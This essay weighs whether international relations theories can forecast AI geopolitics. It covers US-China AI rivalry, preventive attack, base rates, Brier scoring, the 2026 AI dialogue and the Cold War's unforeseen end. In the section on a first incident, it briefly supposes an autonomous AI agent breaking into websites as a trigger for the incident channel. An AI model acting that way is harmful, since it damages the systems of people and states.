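# The limits of international relations theory for forecasting AI geopolitics

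## What a forecast from international relations theory consists of

International relations (IR) theory is a set of general explanations of why states fight, ally, trade and cooperate. It became a university subject after the First World War, and the causes of war have been one of its main topics ever since. Scholars and officials now apply it to artificial intelligence (AI), mostly to the rivalry between the United States and China, and often to the worry that a race for better AI could lead to war between them. People who apply the theory this way are making forecasts, even if they don't call them that.

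### Three families of theory

Realism is the family of theories in which states without a common government compete for power and security. Nobody will rescue a state that falls behind, so each looks after itself, and what one state does for its own safety, such as building missiles, tends to make its neighbours less safe. Realists call this the security dilemma. A realist analysing AI rivalry looks first at who is ahead, by how much, and whether the gap will grow. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) uses this reasoning to warn that the mere possibility of world domination through AI could set off an intense security dilemma and an arms race.

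Liberal institutionalism is the view that institutions, trade and repeated dealings let states cooperate despite rivalry. Rivals who expect to deal with each other again have something to lose by cheating, and inspectors make cheating easier to spot. An institutionalist would start with what both sides want and whether either could check the other's promises. In the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon suggests that the United States and China might find a common interest in keeping AI-designed pathogens away from terrorists, as the United States and the Soviet Union came to do in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. He adds that monitoring would be far harder this time, because the same research has enormous peaceful uses.

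Constructivism is the view that shared ideas, identities and norms shape what states want and fear. The same weapon can alarm a government or not, depending on who holds it. The United States seriously considered striking China's nuclear facilities in the early 1960s, but Matthew Fuhrmann remarks in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* that an American attack on Britain's in the early 1950s is unthinkable. Fuhrmann attributes such contrasts to threat and alliance; a constructivist would also ask where the sense of threat came from. For AI, that means first asking how its development came to be called a "race". Rendall and colleagues observe that the story of a race has taken hold in the United States, while China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

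### Which AI the forecast is about

Forecasts about AI and world politics use three terms that are easy to confuse. One is transformative AI, AI whose effect on the economy and society would be comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. The definition depends on effects, so a very capable system might not qualify if firms and armies took decades to put it to use.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. Kreps and colleagues find that most definitions include performance at or above the human level, a general rather than narrow range of tasks, and some autonomy. Rendall and colleagues set the bar at "the most competent humans". Karl Mueller, who wrote the chapter on preventive attack in Kreps and colleagues' volume, also requires that the system can improve itself. Differing definitions partly explain why a few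 writers hold that AGI is already here while Mueller does not expect it before the 2030s.

Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans in nearly every cognitive task. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a game-theoretic study of a possible moratorium, narrows this to virtually all economically relevant domains. Fearon thinks the concept is barely defined, because nobody can describe in advance what such a system would do, and he prefers to ask what it could *not* do. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat isn't improbable just because it is hard to conceive of, as viruses were before modern medicine.

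The question is pressing in late 2026 because heads of government already talk in these terms. Rendall and colleagues quote Donald Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Kennedy reports on the History Channel's website that Xi Jinping asked Trump in Beijing this year whether their countries could transcend the "Thucydides Trap", the danger of war when a rising power threatens to displace a ruling one.

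### From a theory to a probability

A forecast built on theory needs a causal claim, a reference class of past cases, measured inputs, a model of who decides, and an outcome with a probability and a date. One example is the question "Will the leading AI state face a preventive attack within ten years?", assuming the leading state is the United States and the deadline is October 2036.

A forecaster has to settle the wording of the question before taking any of the steps. Mueller defines a preventive attack loosely, as action to weaken an adversary ahead of a possible conflict, or to remove a threat altogether, by armed force or associated means such as cyberattack. The methods he lists range from missile strikes to sabotage and assassination. A forecaster who counts the covert corruption of one data centre will give a much higher probability than one who counts only missile strikes, even though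 the two may agree about what is likely to happen. Covert attacks are a further problem because the public may never learn of them. Whether an attack counts can also depend on its motive. In a war over Taiwan, China might hit American data centres simply to hurt its enemy, and it is not obvious that Mueller's definition should cover this.

The **causal claim** usually concerns a power shift, which is a change in the relative capabilities of two or more states. One state sees another pulling ahead. If it waits, the other will become too strong to resist, and no promise of restraint the other makes now will bind it then. Fighting now can therefore look better than fighting later, even to a government that would rather not fight. Rendall and colleagues note that states which feared a rival's decisive advantage have gone to war for this reason.

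International relations theory gives only conditional forecasts, such as "if these conditions hold, this outcome is likely". Mueller names two conditions for an attack. Leaders must acquire a motive for using force, and deterrence must then fail, so that they judge an attack worth its risks. The motive depends heavily on what leaders expect. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) traces an all-out race to the belief that the first state to reach AGI will enjoy an overwhelming and lasting advantage. A state that is behind has much less motive to attack if it thinks it can catch up by spying and copying. Mueller considers it quite possible that China would be content to follow quickly and leave the expensive work to the Americans.

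Fearon disputes the causal claim. He argues that a state that can destroy several of its enemy's cities remains dangerous to invade or coerce on vital matters, however capable the enemy's AI is. He thinks AGI is unlikely to make a disarming first strike reliable, because the task is enormously complex, nobody can rehearse it under real conditions, and the defender has cheap countermeasures such as decoys. If he is right, coming second is uncomfortable but survivable, and a nuclear-armed state that falls behind has much less reason to attack.

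The **reference class** is the set of past cases chosen as comparable to the case being forecast. It supplies a base rate, which is how often an event of a given kind has happened in the past. One candidate for AI is attacks on nuclear programmes, where states also feared what a rival was about to acquire. Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen occasions since 1941 when someone targeted nuclear facilities or materials in states without nuclear weapons. His count ends well before June 2025, when Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites.

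To turn a dozen attacks into a base rate, a forecaster has to divide by something, such as the number of nuclear programmes or the number of years each one ran. Many of the attacks came during wars already under way, and some of these were repeat raids on the same plant. Outside such wars, Fuhrmann finds only a handful, including Israel's bombing of an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007. Governments also sometimes came close to attacking and stopped. Indira Gandhi approved a strike on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta, but India called it off at the last minute. A forecaster has to include these near misses to learn what holds governments back.

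The American case also differs from most of Fuhrmann's in ways that his explanation treats as important. None of the non-nuclear states attacked was a democracy. Iraq and Syria each had one facility whose loss would cripple the programme, whereas the American AI industry is large and spread out. The United States also has nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann describes plans and proposals to attack states that had them, including Soviet thoughts of striking China in 1969, but hardly any attacks. In one of those few attacks, Iraq fired Scud missiles at Israel's Dimona reactor during the 1991 Gulf War and missed.

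A different reference class gives a much higher figure. The *Thucydides's Trap Case File* (2015), from Harvard's Belfer Center, lists sixteen cases over five hundred years in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one. Twelve of them (75%) ended in war. But that figure covers whole rivalries, and the question is about a ten-year period. Suppose, for illustration, that a rivalry lasts fifty years and that the risk is the same in every decade. The risk per decade is then about 24%, because a 76% chance of avoiding war in each decade gives a 25% chance of avoiding it in all five (0.76⁵ ≈ 0.25). This is the chance of any kind of war, started by either side. The chance of a preventive attack on the leader would be lower, but the list can't be used to estimate how much lower. If AI is without precedent, as some writers hold, neither class would be much use.

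The forecaster needs **measured inputs** because the causal claim depends on who is strong and how fast that is changing. These figures are hard to get for AI. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI can't be counted as easily as planes or missiles. The speed of change matters a great deal when the question has a deadline. Miles Brundage, in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, forecasts that AI will be capable of most economically valuable computer-based tasks by 2027, which would expose nearly all of the ten-year period to whatever danger follows. Mueller thinks AGI will take more than a few years after it arrives to spread through economies and armed forces. If he is right, a good part of the ten years could pass before the balance of power moves much.

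**The model of who decides.** Many realist arguments treat the state as a single person who weighs gains and losses. In practice, leaders decide based on their own beliefs, and Mueller argues that for deterrence those beliefs matter more than the true state of the technology. If a frightened government believed that AGI made a first strike possible, that belief could start a war even if such a strike were technically impossible. Rendall and colleagues suggest that politicians may instead dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would lower the risk of a preventive war but leave them unaware of other dangers.

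**The outcome, with a probability and a date.** One simple way to reach a number is to multiply the conditions together. The figures here are invented to show the method:

- a 50% chance that within ten years AI gives the United States a lead that its rivals can see growing;
- if so, a 40% chance that a rival's leaders believe the lead will be decisive and lasting;
- if both hold, a 10% chance that they judge an attack workable and order it.

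The product is 2%, and it rises to 6% if the last figure is raised to 30%. Listing the figures separately shows where the theories disagree. Someone persuaded by Fearon will lower the second and third figures, while someone who expects leaders to panic will raise them.

Published judgements rarely take this form. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which studies how the United States might make such a war less likely by holding back, notes that writers differ dramatically over how likely it is. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) work through three scenarios and conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, but that war is more likely as an attempt to preserve a monopoly on AGI than as an attempt to prevent one. The example question leaves out the path they consider more likely, in which the leading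 state attacks to preserve its monopoly.

### How to score a forecast

A forecast can be scored, at least over many questions, if it gives a numerical probability and a date. A word like "low" is too vague to score because it might mean 1% or 15%. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, about nine in ten of the events that a well-calibrated forecaster calls 90% likely will happen.

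The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, averaged over all the forecasts. The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Someone who says 90% about an event that happens scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01. If the event does not happen, the score is (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. Someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25 whatever happens, so a forecaster who scores above 0.25 over many questions would have done better by answering 50% to all of them.

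| Forecast | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 6% | 0.8836 | 0.0036 |
| 2% | 0.9604 | 0.0004 |

Squaring the errors penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Suppose a forecaster gives each of ten events a 90% chance, and nine happen. The average squared error is (9 × 0.01 + 0.81) ÷ 10 = 0.09. If only six happen, the average rises to 0.33, which is worse than the 0.25 from saying 50% every time.

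Rare events need more care because it is easy to score well on them. If five of a hundred questions about attacks come true, a forecaster who answers 5% to every question scores 0.0475 and is perfectly calibrated, without having any idea which five to worry about. Answering 0% every time scores 0.05, which is almost as good, but misses every attack. The fair test of a theory is therefore whether a forecaster using it scores better than one who always answers with the base rate.

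A single question about an attack on the leading AI state would provide little evidence of which forecasters are more accurate. If no attack has happened by October 2036, a forecaster who said 2% and one who said 6% will both have excellent scores, only 0.0032 apart, even though the second thought an attack three times as likely. Finding out which of them is more accurate would take hundreds of comparable questions, which is why studies of expert accuracy pool forecasts on many subjects.

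## Whether these theories are meant to predict

Judging a theory by its forecasts is fair only if the theory is meant to predict, and IR scholars disagree about whether their theories are. Some think a theory that could not have led anyone to expect an event hasn't really explained it. Others treat explanation and prediction as separate tasks and are satisfied with a theory that only explains.

### Explanation and prediction

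The philosopher Carl Hempel gave the classic argument that explanation and prediction differ only in whether the event is already known. In "The Function of General Laws in History" (1942), he held that to explain an event is to deduce it from general laws and the conditions that preceded it. One of his examples is a car radiator that cracks overnight. The conditions are a radiator full of water, a tightly closed cap and a temperature that fell below freezing. The laws concern how water behaves when it freezes and how much pressure the metal can take. Anyone who had known all this the evening before could have used the same deduction to predict the crack.

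Hempel admitted that historians rarely meet this standard. He called most of their explanations "explanation sketches", outlines that leave the laws and conditions vague for others to fill in. Much IR writing on the causes of particular wars consists of such sketches.

Hempel's critics found cases where someone could predict an event without being able to explain it, or explain it without having been able to predict it. A falling barometer predicts a storm but doesn't explain it. Michael Scriven, another philosopher, used the example of paresis, which strikes only people with untreated syphilis. Syphilis explains why a patient has paresis, but a doctor could not have predicted it because most people with untreated syphilis never develop it. Similarly, a power shift might be essential to explaining a war, even though many power shifts pass peacefully. Hempel replied that syphilis alone is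 not a full explanation. He later left open whether every good prediction could serve as an explanation, but he never gave up the claim that every adequate explanation could have served as a prediction.

IR scholars have also argued over Hempel's symmetry. Ray and Russett (1996), in *The Future as Arbiter of Theoretical Controversies*, note that Alexander Wendt, a leading constructivist, and Ian Shapiro had cited one philosopher on its "incoherence". Ray and Russett answer with Merrilee Salmon's chapter in the same volume, where she concludes that nobody has shown that studying society needs entirely different methods from studying nature.

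Kenneth Waltz, the founder of structural realism, wanted his theory to do much less than Hempel's standard demands. His *Theory of International Politics* (1979) rests on two features of the international system: states have no common government, and some are much stronger than others. From these he derived recurring patterns, above all that states tend to balance against concentrations of power. He did not claim to explain why a particular government adopts a particular policy, and wrote that expecting this of his theory would be like expecting the theory of gravitation to explain the path of a falling leaf. Based on his theory, one would expect other states to try to offset a large American lead in AI, but one could not predict whether China will do so by building its own chips, stealing American models or talking to Washington.

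Waltz nevertheless made forecasts. In 1993 he wrote that NATO would not collapse immediately but had only years left, because it had lost its enemy. NATO has since grown from 16 members to 32. In 2000 he attributed NATO's survival to America's wish to keep its influence over European policy. He also said that his theory could predict that a balance of power would return but not when, which may be true but makes the forecast hard to disprove.

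Ray and Russett are more optimistic about prediction. They were answering the complaint, made by the historian John Lewis Gaddis, that IR theory had failed because it did not foresee the end of the Cold War. They value predictions partly because nobody can adjust one to fit an outcome that is still unknown. But they insist that a prediction is conditional. They call an unconditional statement about the future a prophecy, such as the announcement that World War III will begin at 2 p.m. on 11 October 1997.

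A claim about the future is a prophecy if it has no conditions, whether or not it gives a date. Democratic peace theory, the view that democracies rarely fight each other, by contrast supports a conditional prediction. Ray and Russett take it to imply that if the autocratic side in a confrontation becomes more democratic, tensions should fall. They aren't predicting that any autocracy will change, and adding a deadline wouldn't make their claim a prophecy. But if tensions stay high, a defender of the theory can say that the country never became democratic enough. To prevent this, someone has to say in advance how democratic is enough and who will judge.

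Scholars who advise governments can't avoid prediction by saying that they only explain. Gleditsch (2022), in *One without the Other?*, argues that every policy prescription contains a claim about future consequences and is therefore a prediction. Anyone who recommends restricting chip sales to China, for example, is predicting that things will go better with the restrictions than without them. Waltz's modesty about prediction is a fair defence of a theory in academic debate, but it doesn't justify a policy based on that theory.

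### Scenarios in place of laws

In "God Gave Physics the Easy Problems" (2000), Steven Bernstein, Richard Ned Lebow, Janice Gross Stein and Steven Weber argued that physics is the wrong model for the study of world politics. Physicists predict well, they wrote, because they can often isolate a few causes that stay the same. In world politics, causes interact, one crisis changes how leaders handle the next, and people who hear a forecast may act to defeat it. A regularity that held for fifty years can disappear because the people involved have learned from it. They preferred evolutionary biology as a model, since it explains much of the past without predicting which species will appear next. For the future, they proposed scenarios, which are a few distinct stories of how events might unfold, with early signs that would show which one is under way.

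Twenty years later, in *International studies in an unpredictable world*, Fomin, Kokarev and colleagues (2021) checked whether the field had changed. The eighteen researchers, who included the American realist William Wohlforth, started from the TRIP database, a catalogue of articles in leading IR journals, and added substantial coding of their own. They separated "nomoscopic" predictions, which are generalizations, from "idioscopic" ones, which concern a concrete situation. For example, "Rising powers tend to provoke wars" would be nomoscopic, while "China and the United States will not fight over Taiwan before 2030" would be idioscopic. They found that this distinction cut across the field's other divisions over method.

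Researchers have found that a growing number of articles offer predictions but consistently avoid concrete situations. The share of idioscopic predictions has remained small. Even fewer predictions include a concrete story or specify any time period, and most of the idioscopic work belongs to a niche with its own themes and aims.

This supports Bernstein and his co-authors' complaint about what scholars do. It doesn't show that scenarios would produce better forecasts, because the study classified predictions but did not score their accuracy. Fomin and colleagues also acknowledge that scholars' aims and constraints affect the kind of predictions they make, so the gap may have more to do with academic careers than with theory. Either way, the leading journals contain few forecasts with specific dates that could be used to judge how well IR theory predicts.

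### Why a theory does not settle a forecast

Realists claim that states try to offset a rival that threatens to pull far ahead. A forecaster who accepts this claim still cannot tell from it alone whether China will agree to limits on advanced AI by the end of 2028.

The theory doesn't mention AI, so the forecaster has to add auxiliary assumptions, the extra premises that connect a general theory to a particular case. These include whether AI counts as power, whether the United States is ahead, and whether Beijing thinks so. Changing them can reverse the forecast. If Chinese leaders believe they can catch up, the theory suggests that they will race and refuse limits. If they believe they are falling hopelessly behind, it suggests that they will want limits on the Americans and may accept some themselves in exchange.

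The auxiliary assumptions and conditions that a theory needs to produce a forecast also protect the theory when the forecast fails. If the theory, the assumptions and the conditions together imply an event that does not happen, it follows only that at least one of the three is false. The physicist Pierre Duhem made this point about physics early in the twentieth century. Physicists can often test their auxiliary assumptions separately, for instance by checking their instruments, but it is much harder to check an assumption about what the Chinese leadership believed.

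Nearly every claim in IR theory also carries the qualifier "other things being equal", but other things seldom are. An election, a laboratory accident or a friendship between two presidents could change whether China signs an agreement. A forecast depends on how likely such events are, which the theory does not cover. Two forecasters who share a theory can therefore disagree about whether an agreement is more likely than not. Suppose both put the chance of an agreement at 80% if certain conditions hold and 20% if they don't. One thinks the conditions are 30% likely and arrives at 38% (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2), while the other thinks they are 70% likely and arrives at 62%.

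Finally, the theory includes no timescale. The claim that rivals eventually agree to limits is compatible with a 5% chance of agreement each year and with a 20% chance. The chance of agreement within five years is about 23% in the first case and 67% in the second.

### The US–China AI dialogue of 2026

The US-China talks that began in 2026 show how easily each family of theory can explain an event after it has happened. The two presidents discussed AI in Beijing in May. China's foreign ministry said afterwards that they had agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue, and the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, spoke of a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*.

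The formal announcement came at the end of Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which match closely. Both governments announced a dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. But the White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Donald Trump's preferred name for AI, while Beijing called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

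The United States and China both cooperated and competed over AI in November. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Six days later Washington announced a rule to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American chips through data centres in third countries. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, and Beijing threatened countermeasures. Bessent then said the presidents had agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. The two governments set the next round of the AI dialogue for 27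 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report.

A realist can explain all of this. Talking commits neither side to much, and rivals will talk about a shared danger when doing so doesn't weaken either side's position. Where power was at stake, Washington tightened its chip controls. At the start of December Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, said that the United States sought "strategic stability" with China but still insisted on a favourable balance of power in the Indo-Pacific (The Korea Times, *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says*, 2026). If the talks had collapsed, a realist could have explained that too, by saying that rivals don't trust each other.

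A liberal institutionalist can interpret the same months as the early stage of an institution. The presidents met three times between May and November and planned a fourth meeting for December, so each had reason to care about his reputation with the other. Both also fear an accident. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues on practical grounds that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before a crisis comes. If the talks had collapsed, an institutionalist could have blamed the lack of any way to check compliance.

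A constructivist would find the interesting evidence in the language. In 2024 Xi and Joe Biden agreed that humans must control the decision to fire nuclear weapons, and the Shenzhen understanding extends the idea to military decisions generally, which looks like a norm spreading. Even the disagreement over names is consistent with constructivism. Trump claimed that Xi seemed to like the term "super intelligence", but Beijing's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. Constructivism could also have explained a collapse, since each country sees itself as the other's rival.

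These events could have tested each side only if it had committed to a prediction before the September summit. The statements below illustrate such predictions. Each has a deadline of 1 December 2026, and other members of each school might word them differently.

| Theory | Forecast made before the summit | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Realism | If Washington sees its AI lead as vital to security, neither state will accept inspection or a limit on development, and Washington will not trade away chip controls for talks | An agreed limit, an inspection scheme or relaxed controls in return for talks |
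| Liberal institutionalism | If both governments publicly name a shared AI danger and their leaders plan to meet again, they will set up an incident channel with named staff and an agreed threshold for alerts | A channel that exists only as an announcement |
| Constructivism | If both governments describe human control as a shared principle, they will put it in a joint text and use the same terms for it | Separate texts, different terms or an unwritten understanding |

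The realist forecast looks right, but that is little evidence for realism over its rivals. Washington tightened its controls, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance with the Shenzhen understanding. However, few institutionalists would have expected inspections within three months either.

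The institutionalist forecast did worse. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November that public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. The forecast failed unless the governments settled these points in the last days of the month. The constructivist forecast failed because there was no joint text. A constructivist could reasonably object that norms take years to form and that three months was far too short, but should then name a better deadline.

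Evidence favours one theory over another only if it was more likely under that theory. Suppose, with invented figures, that a realist gave the announcement of a dialogue a 60% chance and an institutionalist gave it 80%. Suppose also that, once there was a dialogue, the realist gave a 90% chance that the channel would still lack public staffing and thresholds on 1 December, and the institutionalist gave 60%. If the channel did still lack them on that date, the announcement favours institutionalism by 4 to 3 and the unfinished channel favours realism by 3 to 2. Together they favour realism by 9 to 8. Someone who began by thinking the two theories equally likely would end up favouring realism only slightly, by about 53% to 47%.

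The first serious incident would be a better test. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, says one likely trigger for an alert is an autonomous AI agent breaking into websites or other online resources in either country. An institutionalist should expect the government whose companies built the agent to send a prompt warning, even an embarrassing one, because it will want the same in return. A realist should expect silence whenever a warning would reveal a weakness or a valuable capability. A constructivist who thinks prompt warning is becoming a norm should expect a warning even when the other government would probably never have found out about the incident.

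## The unforeseen end of the Cold War

Almost nobody who used IR theory expected the Cold War to end when and how it did, and this is the theory's best-known failure. Kitchen (2010), in *Understanding the End of the Cold War*, calls the event arguably the most important for the discipline since its first university chair was established in 1919. Critics have treated it as a test that the theories failed. Whether the test was fair depends on what the theorists should have foreseen.

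### What there was to foresee

The end of the Cold War involved at least four developments, and a forecaster could have got some right and others wrong. The Soviet Union under Mikhail Gorbachev retrenched, or cut back its commitments abroad. For example, it left Afghanistan in February 1989. During 1989 it let the communist governments of Eastern Europe fall without sending in troops, although it had sent them into Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968. Germany united inside NATO in October 1990. The Soviet Union broke up in December 1991.

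Suppose, with invented figures, that a forecaster in 1985 gave Soviet retrenchment a 60% chance. She then gave the peaceful loss of Eastern Europe 30%, German unification 50% and a Soviet break-up 40%, each assuming the earlier events had happened. Those estimates would look remarkably far-sighted today, but together they give the whole sequence a chance of under 4% (0.6 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.036). Failing to predict all four events is therefore weak evidence against a theory, but failing to foresee the first is more serious.

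Most leading theorists failed to foresee the end of the Cold War. Waltz had argued in 1979 that a world with two great powers is unusually stable, and he expected it to last. Robert Gilpin, another American realist, wrote in 1981 that large shifts of power had usually ended in a war over who would lead the international system. The historian Paul Kennedy predicted in 1987, two years after Gorbachev took office, that the Soviet empire would survive as a heavily armed superpower. According to *The Future as Arbiter of Theoretical Controversies*, realists tended to expect the Cold War to end violently, perhaps especially if one side's power changed dramatically.

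John Mueller (not the Karl Mueller who writes on AGI) did much better. In March 1986 he told a conference that the confrontation "could be on the verge of terminal improvement". He thought the Soviet Union had strong reasons to give up on world revolution, and that doing so might eventually end the Cold War. Ray and Russett quote the paper with admiration, but they credit Mueller's intuition and his sense of costs and benefits more than any explicit theory.

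### Gaddis's charge

Gaddis made the case against the theorists in "International Relations Theory and the End of the Cold War" (1992). Many of them had said that a science of politics should be able to forecast, so he checked whether theirs had. He examined three approaches:

- the behavioural approach, whose followers collect measurable data on past conflicts and look for regularities;
- the structural approach, above all Waltz's, which starts from the distribution of power among states;
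- the evolutionary approach, whose followers look for long-run trends or cycles in history.

None of the theories had led its users to expect the end of the Cold War. Gaddis concluded that the scientific approach forecast no better than the older methods it was supposed to replace, such as narrative history and informed judgement. In Kitchen's summary of the argument, the theorists had copied a deterministic idea of science just as scientists were beginning to accept unpredictability.

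J. David Singer, whose work Gaddis had used as his main example of the behavioural approach, wrote one of the sharper replies. In *Prediction, Explanation, and the Soviet Exit from the Cold War*, Singer argues that the three approaches are not rivals. One is a method, another is a view about which causes matter, and the third is a view of how history moves, so a scholar can adopt all three, as he did himself. He also observes that historians, Gaddis included, had done no better. This is consistent with Gaddis's argument, since he claimed only that the scientific methods were no better than the old ones, but it also means that the episode gives no reason to return to the old ones.

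The older methods did have one striking success. In 1947 the American diplomat George Kennan predicted that firm but unprovocative treatment by the West would contain the Soviet Union and eventually lead it to behave more like an ordinary great power. He wrote of ten to fifteen years of containment, but it took about forty.

Singer also recalls a scenario he published in 1986. In it, the United States fires a nuclear missile at East Germany in 1988, the Soviets choose not to retaliate, American voters throw out their government in disgust, and the rivalry quickly winds down. The date was roughly right, but the Cold War ended for entirely different reasons. Wohlforth (1998), in *Reality Check*, explains why such a forecast should not count as a success. Many people had predicted that the Cold War would end, some of them in a hot war, but a correct forecast supports a theory only if the event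 came about through the causes the theory names.

### Whether realism can account for Soviet retreat

William Wohlforth, the most persistent defender of realism in this debate, argues in *Ideology and the Cold War* (2000) that a declining Soviet Union could lash out, hold fast, or appease the West and retrench while it repaired its economy, and that the odds favoured retrenchment. Attacking a stronger, nuclear-armed coalition made no sense. In a world with only two superpowers, Moscow couldn't hope to make up for its weakness by luring away America's allies. Using force to keep its own allies would have preserved a small part of its power, but it would also have led to tighter Western sanctions and required ever larger subsidies.

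The Soviet records released since then fit this reasoning quite well. Gorbachev told the Politburo in 1986 that the country was already at the limit of its capabilities and would lose another round of the arms race. Conservatives and many members of the military elite agreed that it could not bear the cost of its position for long. Wohlforth finds that Gorbachev's critics accepted that some retrenchment was necessary and argued mostly about its timing and terms. Stephen Brooks and Wohlforth add in *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War* (2000) that changes in global production had increased the material pressure on Moscow, and that the Kremlin's new ideas were largely a response to it. Robert English objected that this leaves out the independent influence of the "new thinkers" around Gorbachev, and Brooks and Wohlforth replied in *From Old Thinking to New Thinking in Qualitative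 Research*.

Ray and Russett have three objections to Wohlforth's account. First, most realists had expected violence. Second, the balance of power between the United States and the Soviet Union arguably changed only after the Cold War ended, whereas political change inside the Soviet Union clearly came earlier. Third, Wohlforth offered his explanation after the event. The second objection is now weaker, because later evidence indicates that the Soviet economy declined earlier and more steeply than outsiders had believed, but the other two still hold.

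The timing of the retreat is also hard to explain by decline alone. Leonid Brezhnev and his two successors saw the decline too but did not retrench. Gorbachev himself began with "acceleration", an attempt to speed up the existing economy, and turned to deep cuts abroad only when that failed. Wohlforth replies that governments always try the painless remedies first, and that every further year of decline strengthens the case for drastic ones. That is plausible, but it would fit a retreat in 1982 or 1995 equally well. He admits that realists can't predict when such changes will happen and adds that no other general theory does better.

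Realism can therefore be revised to explain the Soviet retreat. The revision makes the retreat look likely in hindsight, but it does not show that a realist in 1985 had good reason to expect it. Wohlforth (2011), in *No one loves a realist explanation*, argues that realist accounts have survived the new evidence, but acknowledges that almost all scholars who write on the subject reject them. Part of the problem, as Wohlforth himself noted in 1998, is that scholars on every side rarely state what evidence their arguments imply, so new archival documents cannot settle the dispute.

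### Questions nobody asked and facts nobody had

Ted Hopf, who replied to Gaddis in 1993, thought the theories were less to blame than the sociology of the discipline, which kept scholars from asking the right questions. Scholars cannot use a theory to predict that the Soviet Union might withdraw from the Cold War if they never ask whether it could.

Singer writes that foundations, government agencies and the press rewarded specialists who accepted the standard view of the Soviet threat, and that security clearances and consulting fees went to people who didn't question it. He also showed bias himself in 1985, when he and several colleagues turned down invitations to a conference in Geneva on "Post-Soviet Russia" because the Unification Church (the "Moonies") was behind it and ardent cold warriors supported it. He later read the four volumes that came out of the conference, found them serious,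 and wrote that he owed the organizers an apology.

Hopf convincingly explains why there were so few forecasts, but his explanation can't show that the theories would have been right if more people had consulted them. It also fits American scholars better than others. Singer reports that West Europeans had more contact with Soviet colleagues and held less rigid views, but hardly any of them foresaw 1989 either.

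In *Why did we get the end of the Cold War wrong?*, Michael Cox (2009) blames the specialists on the Soviet Union. He argues that they had built elaborate theories of the country as the living alternative to market capitalism, which led most of them to conclude that the system would endure whatever its problems. An IR theorist who relied on their work would have started with a mistaken view of the Soviet Union.

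There is good evidence that observers misjudged the Soviet bloc's economic strength. Wohlforth reports that the Soviet budget deficit appeared in 1985, earlier than observers had thought, and constrained policy more than they had realised. Defence and subsidies to allies took a larger share of Soviet resources than all but the most pessimistic analysts had estimated. East Germany was virtually bankrupt by November 1989. Still, better figures would not have been enough to foresee the end of the Cold War. American officials believed throughout the 1980s that power was shifting in their favour, and they were surprised too.

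### Forecasts that came close

Ray and Russett defend the discipline by pointing to a forecasting model based on rational choice, the knowledge of country specialists, and democratic peace theory. The model's record on this event is weak. Decision Insights, the company that sold forecasts based on it, predicted the break-up of the Soviet Union only after the attempted coup of August 1991, about four months before the country dissolved.

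Democratic peace theory did better. In an essay published in 1982, Russett warned that liberalization in the Soviet Union could revive separatist movements and split "the world's last great colonial empire". He saw the link between reform and break-up almost a decade before the Soviet Union collapsed. But his prediction was conditional on reform, and he presented the danger of break-up as an obstacle to it, so the prediction gave no reason to expect a reformer like Gorbachev.

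The order of events also fits the theory poorly, because much of the thaw came before most of the democratization. Freedom House, an American organization that rates countries from 1 (most free) to 7, gave the Soviet Union the worst possible scores for political rights and civil liberties in 1986. The scores had improved only to 6 and 5 by 1988, and they reached 3 and 3 at the end of 1990. Yet Gorbachev and Ronald Reagan signed a treaty abolishing a whole class of nuclear missiles in December 1987. Ray and Russett could answer that the first steps towards democracy matter most, but then the theory would need to include a threshold.

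The most impressive forecast came from outside IR. The American sociologist Randall Collins published a theory of how states gain and lose territory in 1978 and applied it to the Soviet Union in 1980. Brzechczyn's *O dwóch prognozach upadku realnego socjalizmu*, a Polish comparison of two forecasts of communism's fall, sets out the theory's five principles. Larger and richer states expand at the expense of smaller and poorer ones. States with natural borders and few neighbours have an advantage over states surrounded by rivals. A surrounded state that faces enemies on several fronts tends to fragment. A state on the edge of a region tends to absorb a surrounded state it confronts or turn it into a buffer. An empire falls apart when military control costs more than its resources can support.

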